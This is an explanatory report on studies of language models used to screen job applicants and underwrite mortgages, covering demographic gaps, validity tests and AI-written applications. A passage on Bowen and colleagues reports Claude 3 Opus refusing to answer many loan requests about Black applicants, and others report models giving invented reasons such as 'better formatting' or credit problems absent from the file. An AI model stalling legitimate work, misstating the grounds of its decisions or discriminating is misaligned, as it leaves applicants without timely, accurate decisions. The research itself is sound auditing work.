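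Whether the effect of wording counts as bias depends on what the wording conveys. Research on recommendation letters has found that writers describe women in more communal terms than men. If real applications follow the same pattern, a model that suggests higher pay for "decisive" applicants than for "empathetic" ones will suggest lower pay for women, even after an employer has deleted their names. But a phrase such as "business leader" may describe relevant experience. The phrases tested came from lists that a language model had generated, and the researchers did not ask people how they came across.

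The study also tested older or small models, which limits what it shows about current practice. OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the Llama and Mistral models are small. Most of the models Gao and colleagues tested are also small or from their makers' cheaper lines. Stronger models may give different results. Vohra and Ravikiran's test, which included newer models, found no significant racial or gender gap in hiring.

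### Why one model can favour women in callbacks and men in pay

GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both studies, favoured women by 1.85 points in Gao and colleagues' callbacks, but in the recruiter role it estimated salaries 1.2% higher for the male versions of Keita and colleagues' résumés. The results are compatible because the studies used different cues. Gao and colleagues changed only the name. The higher salaries in Keita and colleagues' study came from the wording of the résumés. In the swapped résumés, a man's name, title and pronouns did not significantly raise GPT-4o-mini's estimates.

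That explanation doesn't work for every model. DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points in callbacks, yet the DeepSeek model that Keita and colleagues tested as a recruiter gave 1.47% more pay to candidates with a man's name, title and pronouns when the wording was otherwise the same. The two studies may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but the two tasks could also draw on different patterns in the training data. A salary estimate is partly a prediction of what similar people earn, and men still earn more than comparable women. A callback decision is closer to a judgement about who deserves a chance, and developers have the most reason to train for equal treatment in such judgements. Neither study tested this idea.

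An employer that used such a model both to choose whom to interview and to set pay could interview more women but offer them lower pay. If the employer checked only the callbacks, it would conclude that the model favoured women.

### The wording of the job advertisement

The job advertisement can also change how a model rates different groups. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiments, six small models rated how well a job suited a candidate on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompts stated the candidate's gender or race outright. In the gender experiment, half of the advertisements used "agentic" language, such as "competitive" and "decisive", and half used "communal" language, such as "collaborative" and "supportive".

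Women scored 6.72 on average for the agentic advertisements and 7.53 for the communal ones. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, a difference that could be due to chance. Women were therefore 0.13 points behind men in agentic jobs and 0.42 points ahead in communal jobs, so the models seem to have favoured women for caring and cooperative work more than they marked them down for competitive work. The researchers, however, describe the result as a penalty for women in agentic jobs. The two sets of advertisements also had different job titles, though most of the effect remained when the models read only the descriptions.

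To test for differences by race, the researchers wrote two advertisements for each of 20 jobs. One stressed equal opportunity, and the other used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that studies of elite hiring have linked to exclusion. The second version lowered scores for every group, but it lowered Black candidates' scores the most.

| Candidate | Equal-opportunity wording | "Cultural fit" wording | Drop |
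|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | 1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | 2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | 1.97 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | 1.57 |

White candidates scored lowest under both wordings, but "cultural fit" language removed most of the advantage that Black candidates had under the equal-opportunity wording. An audit that used only one style of advertisement could badly misjudge the size of the gap. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and they read an explicit racial label, which few real applications contain, so the results are weak evidence about larger models that see only a name.

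### Age and disability

Human employers discriminate against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities, according to a meta-analysis of field experiments that Keita and colleagues cite. Researchers have tested language models for age and disability bias much less often.

The clearest evidence on age comes from Bone and colleagues, who found that all ten of their finished models favoured applicants under 35 over those above 45, by between 1.2 and 12.7 points. Post-training widened the gap in eight of the ten, and by 3.6 points on average. Granite 4 lost its racial bias in post-training but went from no age gap to one of 10.0 points. For one model, Olmo 3, the researchers could examine versions saved during post-training, and they traced the increase to the step in which the model learns from example answers.

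The résumés signalled age only through the graduation date, so an older applicant had the same jobs and skills as a younger one despite having had many more years to acquire them. A model may have treated this as a sign of slow progress. A recruiter could draw the same inference, but this possibility makes it harder to attribute the gap to age alone.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025) had GPT-4o mini write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations and then score them. The model made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names, and gave them almost a year less experience. It scored older applicants higher, and older men highest, but among young applicants it scored women higher than men. Because the model had written the résumés, the older applicants probably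 had more experience, so their higher scores don't show that it favors older people over equally qualified younger ones.

Asking models for their opinions cannot replace testing their decisions. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models rated their agreement with statements such as "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers." All ten rejected that claim, and nine leaned towards older workers overall. But the models that Bone and colleagues tested chose younger applicants when asked to make a decision.

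In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rank two versions of a graduate student's CV for a research job. One version had four extra items related to a disability: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership. This version was stronger, but GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. The number of first-place rankings ranged from zero in ten trials for autism and one in ten for deafness to five in ten for blindness. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not hurt the applicant.

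GPT-4's written reasons suggest how this happened. GPT-4 often described the disability items as diversity work and the applicant's research as narrower, although the research was identical. The word "commendable" appeared only in descriptions of the disability versions, usually before a criticism. The experiment used one CV, one job and ten trials per condition with a model that is now old, so it shows that such bias can occur but not how common it is today.

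### How small gaps add up

Gaps of one or two points affect many people when employers process millions of applications. VoxDev's article estimates that GPT-3.5's biases could affect about 150,000 Black men, 190,000 Black women and 820,000 White women in the US, even if employers used AI only for entry-level jobs. The estimate appears to assume that all employers use AI with the same cutoff, so it is better read as an upper bound.

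Small gaps also add up for a person who applies to many employers. Suppose one applicant has a 10% chance of a callback from each employer and another has an 8% chance. If each sends 20 applications and the decisions are independent, the first has a 12% chance of getting no callbacks (0.9²⁰) and the second has a 19% chance (0.92²⁰).

Employers' decisions won't be independent if they use the same model or similar ones. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models chose that person less than half the time. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the post-trained models agreed more about qualifications. The gap between the most and least excluded demographic groups widened from 5.4 to 9.5 percentage points, although the highest rate fell from 2.9 to 1.8 times the lowest. Age made the biggest difference,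 with the post-trained models excluding 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

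## Do models pick the better-qualified applicant?

A model can treat every group alike and still choose badly. An employer that tossed a coin for each applicant would advance about half of every group, giving an impact ratio close to 1.0, without learning who could do the job. Paired tests can't detect this failure because the two applications in each pair are equally good by design. In Gao and colleagues' test, one model called back 91% of applicants and another 13%, but the results don't show which rate was closer to right.

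*Validity* is how well a score or ranking tracks what the employer wants to select for, such as ability to do the job. It matters legally because an employer may have to show that a tool that disadvantages a protected group is related to the job.

Researchers can rarely compare a model's choices with how well applicants later performed, which would be the obvious check. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, and it may need months to judge the ones it hired. In studies that use invented résumés, there are no real applicants whose performance could be measured. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as recruiters' ratings or past hiring decisions, but a model that agrees with recruiters may share their mistakes and prejudices.

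### Pairs with a known answer

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, avoided human judgements by building pairs in which one candidate is better by construction. Their rule compares sets of qualifications. If *R*(*a*) is the set of job-relevant qualifications that candidate *a* has, then:

- if *R*(*a*) contains everything in *R*(*b*) and something more, a valid screener chooses *a*;
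- if *R*(*a*) = *R*(*b*), a valid screener has no preference.

They collected 186 job descriptions and had a language model sort the qualifications in each into required and preferred. The model then wrote a base résumé that met exactly the required ones. Removing one, two or three required qualifications made a weaker candidate, and adding one, two or three preferred qualifications made a stronger one. To make equally qualified pairs, they reworded the base résumé and added names, awards or memberships that signalled different races and genders. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote a set of résumés, in case a model favoured its own text.

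Nine models then compared the pairs, in random order, and could choose either candidate or decline to choose. The ranges in the table cover the two sets of résumés. The column for real résumés comes from a smaller check, in which the researchers added and removed qualifications in résumés that software engineers had posted on Reddit.

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Correct, real résumés | Declined to choose, equal pairs |
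|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 90% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 90% | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 81% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 83% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 66% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 43% | 96% |

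The best models almost always picked the better candidate when the two differed by three qualifications. When they differed by only one, even Claude Sonnet 4 failed to do so in about a tenth of pairs. Castleman and colleagues suspect such close comparisons are common in competitive hiring, where many applicants cluster near the cutoff.

In eight of the nine models, at least 84% of these errors were refusals to choose. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest score on real résumés, but it declined to choose in 57% of those pairs and picked the better candidate in nearly all the rest. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher but is probably the worse screener, since it picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. A refusal takes some of a recruiter's time if both candidates go forward, but the stronger candidate can lose if the software needs a strict ranking and breaks ties arbitrarily.

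When the candidates were equal, the right answer was always to decline to choose. The better models usually did, while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B mostly picked someone. Some of the models' written reasons described the candidates as equally qualified and then cited "better formatting", although the formatting was much the same.

When the researchers removed the option to decline, the models chose White men least often, the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' later results. GPT-5 showed almost no such difference. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate model overall, chose some groups more often than others.

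These pairs are among the easiest hiring decisions, because one candidate has all the other's qualifications and more. Real applicants usually have different strengths, and the test does not show how well a model weighs a better degree against two more years of experience. Average accuracy also fell by 9 percentage points on the real résumés, and by 6 points when the job was nurse practitioner rather than software engineer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better when candidates are closely matched.

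### Scores, verdicts and comparisons

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) applied the same method to four open models, including the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, and varied the kind of answer they asked for. They wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. Fifteen experts in those fields agreed with the intended order of the candidates 81% of the time on average, so some specialists would dispute even the "known" answers.

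Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications most reliably, and yes-or-no decisions reflected the fewest changes. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. When asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time, so its answers would not have shown an employer that any qualifications were missing.

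An employer that shortlists applicants by score could end up with a very different shortlist if it changes models and keeps its old cutoff. Roy and colleagues found that the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for two of the other models.

Asking a model to list the qualifications present seems safer, because a recruiter can check the list against the résumé. All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were much less consistent with removed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals, and MiniMax-M3 only 26%.

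When models compared résumés side by side, order again affected their choices. All four models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first, though some of their other answers may have been ties, which were allowed. In lists of four, the strongest candidate did best when listed last. Rozado found an advantage for the first candidate, as did Vohra and Ravikiran, so an employer can't assume which position a model will favor. Scoring applicants one at a time avoids the problem.

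### The same qualifications in different words

Applicants with the same qualifications describe them differently, and software that extracts text from a PDF may jumble it. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) measured how much this matters. They took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of jobs and the skills they need, and invented two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each.

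Each candidate's résumé came in five versions: an original in bullet points, a padded one, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with a scrambled layout. An automatic check threw out 5 of the 510 résumés because the facts had changed. The models scored every résumé separately, and the researchers then compared the scores of two candidates at a time. They calculated two figures:

- validity, the share of pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher;
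- the flip rate, the share of comparisons that came out differently once both résumés changed from the original to another version.

Llama-3.1-8B did best, with a validity of 78.1%, but 29.6% of its comparisons flipped. Mistral-7B reached 64.4%, with 41.4% flipped. Two keyword-matching programs flipped only 4% to 5% of the time, but they put the stronger candidate ahead in fewer than half of the pairs. They were stable partly because the rewritten résumés kept many of the key phrases.

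A flip may correct an earlier error, and the rate also counts changes from a tie to a slight preference. About a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates at the same level, where a one-point change in score is enough to cause a flip. The 29.6% rate therefore overstates how often a clearly better candidate fell behind a weaker one. It does show that layout and prose style can decide close cases, and an applicant cannot know which style a particular model scores higher.

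All the models were small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be steadier. Prompt format also affected the results, as Llama-3.1-8B's validity was only 62.2% until Chen and Xiao put their request into the chat format the model had learned in training. An employer's software supplier could easily make the same mistake without noticing.

### Evidence from real hiring

The best field evidence comes from language models that interview applicants instead of reading their résumés. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on micro1, a recruitment platform with which two of the four authors are affiliated. The platform's AI interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task for technical jobs and rates each skill on a four-step scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior".

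In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly divided them between two sets of recruiters. One set saw each applicant's résumé and a keyword-based match score, while the other also saw the AI's report. Both sets drew up shortlists. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had chosen whom then interviewed the finalists. Of those chosen with the AI report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference was 17.5 points among 140 finalists, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time.

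The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior programming job. About three-quarters were invited to the AI interview, and the rest went through ordinary screening. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the last interview, 19 finalists from the AI group passed, compared with 12 from the other group, a gap of 20 percentage points. With so few finalists, chance would produce a gap that large about 15% of the time. Adjusting for the applicants' characteristics widened the gap to 26 points and made chance a less likely explanation. The AI group also had almost three times as many applicants for the same 35 places, which the researchers estimate could account for up to 4.5 points of the gap.

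Both experiments compare recruiters who had more information with those who had less. The results suggest that an AI interview supplies evidence that résumés lack. In the second experiment, 21% of those who completed the interview had listed at least one required skill in which the AI gave them the lowest rating. An outside developer reviewed 60 of the transcripts and agreed with the AI 96% of the time on whether the applicant had shown a skill. Because people drew up every shortlist, the results don't show that a model chooses better than a person or can judge a résumé.

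The AI's ratings improved predictions most for people with short careers. Aka and colleagues used the platform's past records to test how much the ratings helped predict who would pass the final interview. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding the ratings raised AUC from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others.

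Three-quarters of the applicants invited to the AI interview never completed it, and the recruiters in practice ignored them. In these experiments, the people who dropped out had only slightly weaker résumés than those who stayed. But the paper also cites a trial by Avery and colleagues in which a compulsory AI-evaluated interview deterred the best-qualified applicants and women the most. An employer could therefore choose more accurately from a worse pool. Neither experiment followed anyone into the job. Both measured success by another interview, in which people who talk well about their skills have the same advantage as they had with the AI.

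*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine general models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, with a specialised model called Match Score on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Match Score belongs to Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software and employs all the researchers. It reached an AUC of 0.85, while the general models scored between 0.74 and 0.77. Match Score's lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, and the best general model's was 0.809.

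Eightfold has an obvious interest in this result, and the test suits its product. A candidate counted as successful after an on-site interview, an offer or a hire, all of which are employers' decisions. Eightfold had trained Match Score on earlier hiring data, whereas the general models saw no examples. If the recruiters had seen Match Score or something like it when they made those decisions, its advantage would be partly circular. A model trained for the task plausibly predicts employers' choices better than a general chatbot does, but Anzenberg and colleagues did not test whether those choices were good.

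### Do models prefer applications written by AI?

Many applicants now write their résumés and cover letters with the same models that employers use to read them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model favours its own writing. They started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. It then chose the stronger of the two summaries, its own and the human one, shown in random order without the rest of the résumé or a job description.

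The model's version might simply be better written. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues adjusted for features such as length, tone and vocabulary. The remaining self-preference was between 67% and 82% in the larger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. These percentages are the difference between two probabilities. If *p* is the chance that a model picks its own summary over an equally good human one, then:

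self-preference = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

A self-preference of 82% means the model picks its own text 91% of the time. The adjustment can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs. The three models in this check tended to choose their own summary even where the human judges preferred the original.

The researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how this could affect a shortlist. Each pool had ten résumés for four interview places. Five had human-written summaries, and the other five had summaries of the same candidates written by the model. The model's versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Real pools don't contain every candidate twice, and the advantage shrinks as more applicants use AI,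 because fewer of the competing résumés are human-written.

"Self-preference" may also be the wrong name for most of this effect. The main test compared a model's own text with human text, so a general preference for AI-written text would produce the same result. The pattern was much weaker when the researchers compared a model's text with another model's. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12% to 16%, while GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own. With human judgements as the measure of quality, none of the three models showed a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

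Two remedies reduced the preference for AI text over human text. Telling the model not to consider who or what had written the résumé lowered it from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3-70B. A majority vote with two very small models lowered it to between 23% and 30%. The vote may pick the stronger candidate less often, though, because one of the small models, Llama-3.2-3B, put the stronger candidate ahead in only 55% of Chen and Xiao's pairs. A vote can become less biased just because some of the models in it are close to guessing.

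Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, asked what happens when every applicant uses AI. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, or both, producing 414,000 evaluations. All the letters ended with the same gender-neutral name.

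When the evaluators saw only the letter, scores depended on which model wrote it. For the same candidate, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and letters by the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.53 points below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the best writer's advantage shrank to 0.12 points, and GPT-4o-mini's letters went from 0.44 points above average to slightly below. By comparison, the candidates whose CVs best matched the job scored 2.25 points higher than the others on the CV alone. With both documents, evaluators still showed some preference for their own letters, but it was at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost none.

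Small differences in score can still change who makes a shortlist. The researchers had each evaluator pick the strongest 25 of the 50 candidates based on their CVs. They gave those candidates letters by one writer and the other 25 candidates letters by another, then counted how many of the strong candidates dropped out of the top half. About two dropped out even when everyone used the same writer. In the worst pairing, where the strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and the others used DeepSeek V3.2, another 1.8 dropped out.

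That figure is the most extreme of 110 possible pairings, and most applicants would face a smaller risk. Pagan and colleagues included Llama-3.1-8B to represent people who can't pay for a better model and run a small one on their own computer. Such applicants seem more likely to use the free version of a major chatbot. However, the experiment included no human-written letters, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest that people who write their own would be at a greater disadvantage.

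### What a tailored letter no longer reveals

When the evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' experiment saw only the applicant's letter, they gave by far the most credit for text that closely resembled the job advertisement. Employers once had good reason to value this too, because tailoring a letter to a particular advertisement took effort, and suitable applicants had more reason to make that effort.

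Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied tailored proposals as a signal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short programming jobs with a price and a written proposal. Before language models spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the work. After language models spread, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's AI tool, those that took less effort were more tailored.

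The researchers then built a mathematical model of the market as it was before language models, and removed the signal completely. Simulated employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they were at a disadvantage when employers had little except price to go on. These percentages are for a market in which employers learn nothing from writing, and do not measure what has happened.

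Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform after it introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and it also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on the platform's score for past work, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. The researchers found no change in the overall number of hires, in wages or in how often workers completed their jobs.

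The two studies are compatible, since employers who lose one source of information can turn to another. They differ on how good the substitute is. Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, which would make past ratings a poor replacement. Cui and colleagues found a steady completion rate, which suggests that employers coped, at least in the first five months. A more capable screening model would not recover the lost information, because weak and strong applicants can now submit equally well-tailored letters. Newcomers stand to lose the most when employers rely on work history instead, because they have none.

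## What happens when a model decides on a loan?

The underwriter, the person or program that assesses a loan application, first approves or denies the loan. If the loan is approved, the underwriter also sets its price, mainly the interest rate. A US lender that denies a loan has to give the applicant specific reasons. A language model can treat groups differently at any of these steps, so groups with equal approval rates may still get different prices or reasons for denial.

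The main facts in a mortgage decision are the applicant's income, the sum requested and the credit score. Underwriters also look at the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of income that goes to debt payments, and the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the property's value. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA), US lenders report most of these facts along with their decisions and their reasons for denials. The public data leave out credit scores, which limits their use in research.

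Human lenders already deny some groups more often than others. In 2023, they denied 16.6% of Black applicants for standard home-purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic White applicants, according to official figures cited in *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026). Most of that gap reflects differences in risk, such as lower credit scores, according to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025). After accounting for the risk factors they could observe, Bhutta and colleagues found a remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, and they think other risk factors explain at least part of it.

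### Early tests that stated the applicant's race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) ran the first paired test of language models as underwriters. They took 1,000 real applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, one for each combination of race (Black or White) and credit score (640, 715 or 790). They gave GPT-4 Turbo each of the 6,000 versions as a short list of facts and asked it whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge, between 3% and 10%.

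The model approved White applicants 8.5 percentage points more often than Black applicants, and it charged Black applicants 0.35 percentage points more in interest. Raising an applicant's credit score by 61 points increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a White applicant's to have the same chance of approval.

GPT-4 Turbo's approvals matched the real lenders' decisions in 92.3% of cases. The lenders had approved about 92% of the applications, so a program that approved every application would have done almost as well.

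A revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (2025), shows that the gaps were wider for riskier borrowers. At a credit score of 654, they reached 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 47 basis points in price. On an average loan of $334,000, that price difference would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

The revised version also compares eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. All eight charged Black applicants more, but only five approved them less often. Meta's two Llama 3 models approved 99% to 100% of all applications, so there was almost no room for an approval gap and their bias appeared only in the price. Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every request about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. It often replied instead that it was uncomfortable with race being a factor. In a working system, these unanswered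 requests could leave Black applicants waiting longer for a decision.

A real lender would have no reason to state the applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested weaker cues. Given names instead of racial labels, GPT-4 Turbo approved White applicants 1.3 percentage points more often and charged Black applicants 10 basis points more. In a comparison of cities within each state, the model charged applicants 6 basis points more in the cities with the largest shares of Black residents than in those with the smallest. The difference in approvals between these cities could be due to chance.

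When the researchers put "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question, the approval gap disappeared and the price gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the price gap. The researchers tested these prompts only on applications that stated the applicant's race.

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) found that the direction of the bias could depend on how much other information about the borrower the prompt included. The simple prompt described a Black or White man who had walked into a bank to obtain a loan, and gave only his credit score. The more realistic prompt was a mortgage application that also included his income, the loan amount and both ratios. Five open models set interest rates for 197 simulated borrowers.

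The researchers also replaced the racial label with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where less than 1% of students are Black. The table shows differences in basis points, and positive numbers mean that the Black applicant, or the one from Howard, paid more.

| Model | Race, simple set-up | Race, realistic set-up | University, realistic set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
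| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

In the simple set-up, which used a short prompt, Command R set interest rates almost one percentage point lower for Black applicants than for White applicants. In the realistic set-up, it and the other four models all charged Black applicants more. A lender that had tested Command R only in the simple set-up would have wrongly concluded that White applicants were the group that needed protection.

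Four of the five gaps in the realistic set-up exceed the risk-adjusted gap of 6.5 basis points that Cook and Kazinnik cite for human lenders. The averages also do not show how large the differences were within some pairs. Llama 3.1 70B gave different rates to only 17% of the pairs, so its average gap of 32 basis points amounts to about 1.9 percentage points for each of those pairs. The university results are harder to interpret because Brigham Young is a Mormon university, so the two names also signal religion.

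A model could also favor a group in approvals but charge it higher rates. In the simple set-up, Mistral was more confident about approving Black men with credit scores below 600, yet it set them higher rates. The racial gap in rates also depended on the role Mistral was given. As a "white loan officer" it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than White applicants, and as a "Black loan officer" it charged them 37 basis points less. With the full application, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 and 7 basis points respectively.

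More recent tests that used only names to signal race have found much less disparity. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that included credit scores. The applications in each pair were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name. They found no racial gap in approvals, although the numbers the model computed internally still differed by race. Their main tests gave similar results on Llama 3.1 8B and a Qwen model. Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested newer and stronger models, also found no significant gap in loan approvals.

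### The same borrower in two neighbourhoods

An applicant's neighbourhood can indicate their race even when the file contains no name. Agarwal and colleagues tested neighbourhood as a proxy for race in the largest of these experiments. They started with 42,436 home-purchase applications that lenders in California, Georgia, Illinois, New York and Texas had denied in 2023. They then kept applications from census tracts (small statistical areas) where at least half of the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

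For each of these applications, they looked for a tract in the same metropolitan area that was at least 70% White and had a similar income level. This produced 8,373 pairs. One version of each application listed the income level and minority share of the real tract, and the other listed those of the White tract. The applicant's income, loan amount, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio were the same in both versions.

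Four small open models judged both versions under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 evaluations. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B are general models. Llama-Open-Finance-8B is a version of Llama with extra training on financial text.

Without an anti-bias prompt, Llama-3.1-8B denied the minority-tract version significantly more often in all 15 combinations of state and group. The widest gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where it denied 54.7% of minority-tract versions and 34.0% of White-tract versions, a difference of 20.6 points before rounding. The finance model had significant gaps in 13 combinations, and Qwen in 11. Mistral had only two, both under 3 points.

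Llama-3.1-8B's gap averaged 12.0 points over the 15 combinations. That average gives the 44 applications from Black tracts in California the same weight as the 1,690 from Hispanic tracts there. Weighting every pair equally gives a gap of about 10.4 points, which is still several times the gap that remains among human lenders after adjustment for risk.

Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap by name. Both results can be right, because a Black name is an indirect cue, whereas Agarwal and colleagues' prompt stated the tract's minority population as a percentage, next to the financial facts. A model could easily treat a number in that position as relevant to the decision. Lenders have little reason to include this figure in a prompt, and an ordinary address would be a weaker cue.

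The prompt also lacked a credit score, savings and employment history, because the public data do not contain them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information. Cook and Kazinnik's results suggest that extra financial facts can shrink a gap, but not in every model.

The choice of applications probably widened the gaps further. Real lenders had denied all of them, so many were borderline or weak, and Bowen and colleagues found the largest racial gaps among risky loans. A model that read all mortgage applications, most of which lenders approve, might show a smaller average gap. The matching also left out about 53% of the eligible applications from Hispanic tracts in Texas because they had no suitable White tract to compare with.

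### Disparity in the reasons for denial

Each time a model denied a loan, it had to choose its reasons from the nine that lenders use in HMDA reports. The nine include the debt-to-income ratio, credit history, collateral, insufficient cash, an incomplete application and "other". Agarwal and colleagues compared the reasons in pairs where the model had denied both versions.

All four models tended to give more reasons for the minority-tract version. The clearest case was Mistral. For Hispanic tracts in New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the minority-tract version and 2.56 for the White-tract version. An audit of approvals alone would have missed this difference, because Mistral had almost no gap in denials.

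The models also differed in which reasons they added. The table shows some of the larger gaps, measured by the share of denials in which each model cited a given reason.

| Model | Reason | Tracts | Minority-tract version | White-tract version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Collateral | Hispanic, New York | 39.7% | 25.4% |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Insufficient cash | Hispanic, New York | 35.3% | 18.0% |
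| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Credit history | Black, Georgia | 52.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Incomplete application | Black, Illinois | 78.1% | 66.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Other | Hispanic, New York | 51.3% | 7.7% |

The prompts contained no information about credit history, but the finance model cited credit problems for almost half of the applicants when they appeared to live in White tracts, and for more than half when the same people appeared to live in Black tracts. Qwen likewise described most of the applications as incomplete, although both versions of each application had the same fields.

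These errors could harm an applicant even if the denial was correct. Someone who reads that credit history was the problem may spend months trying to repair a good record before applying again. A stated reason of "Other" gives the applicant nothing to correct or dispute.

The added reasons did not come from the real lenders' decisions. Agarwal and colleagues compared each model's list with the lender's using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of reasons on both lists by the number that appear on either. If a lender cited only the debt-to-income ratio and the model cited that plus two other reasons, the similarity would be 1/3. The average similarities ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. For three of the models, the match was slightly worse for the minority-tract version, even though the lender had seen that version.

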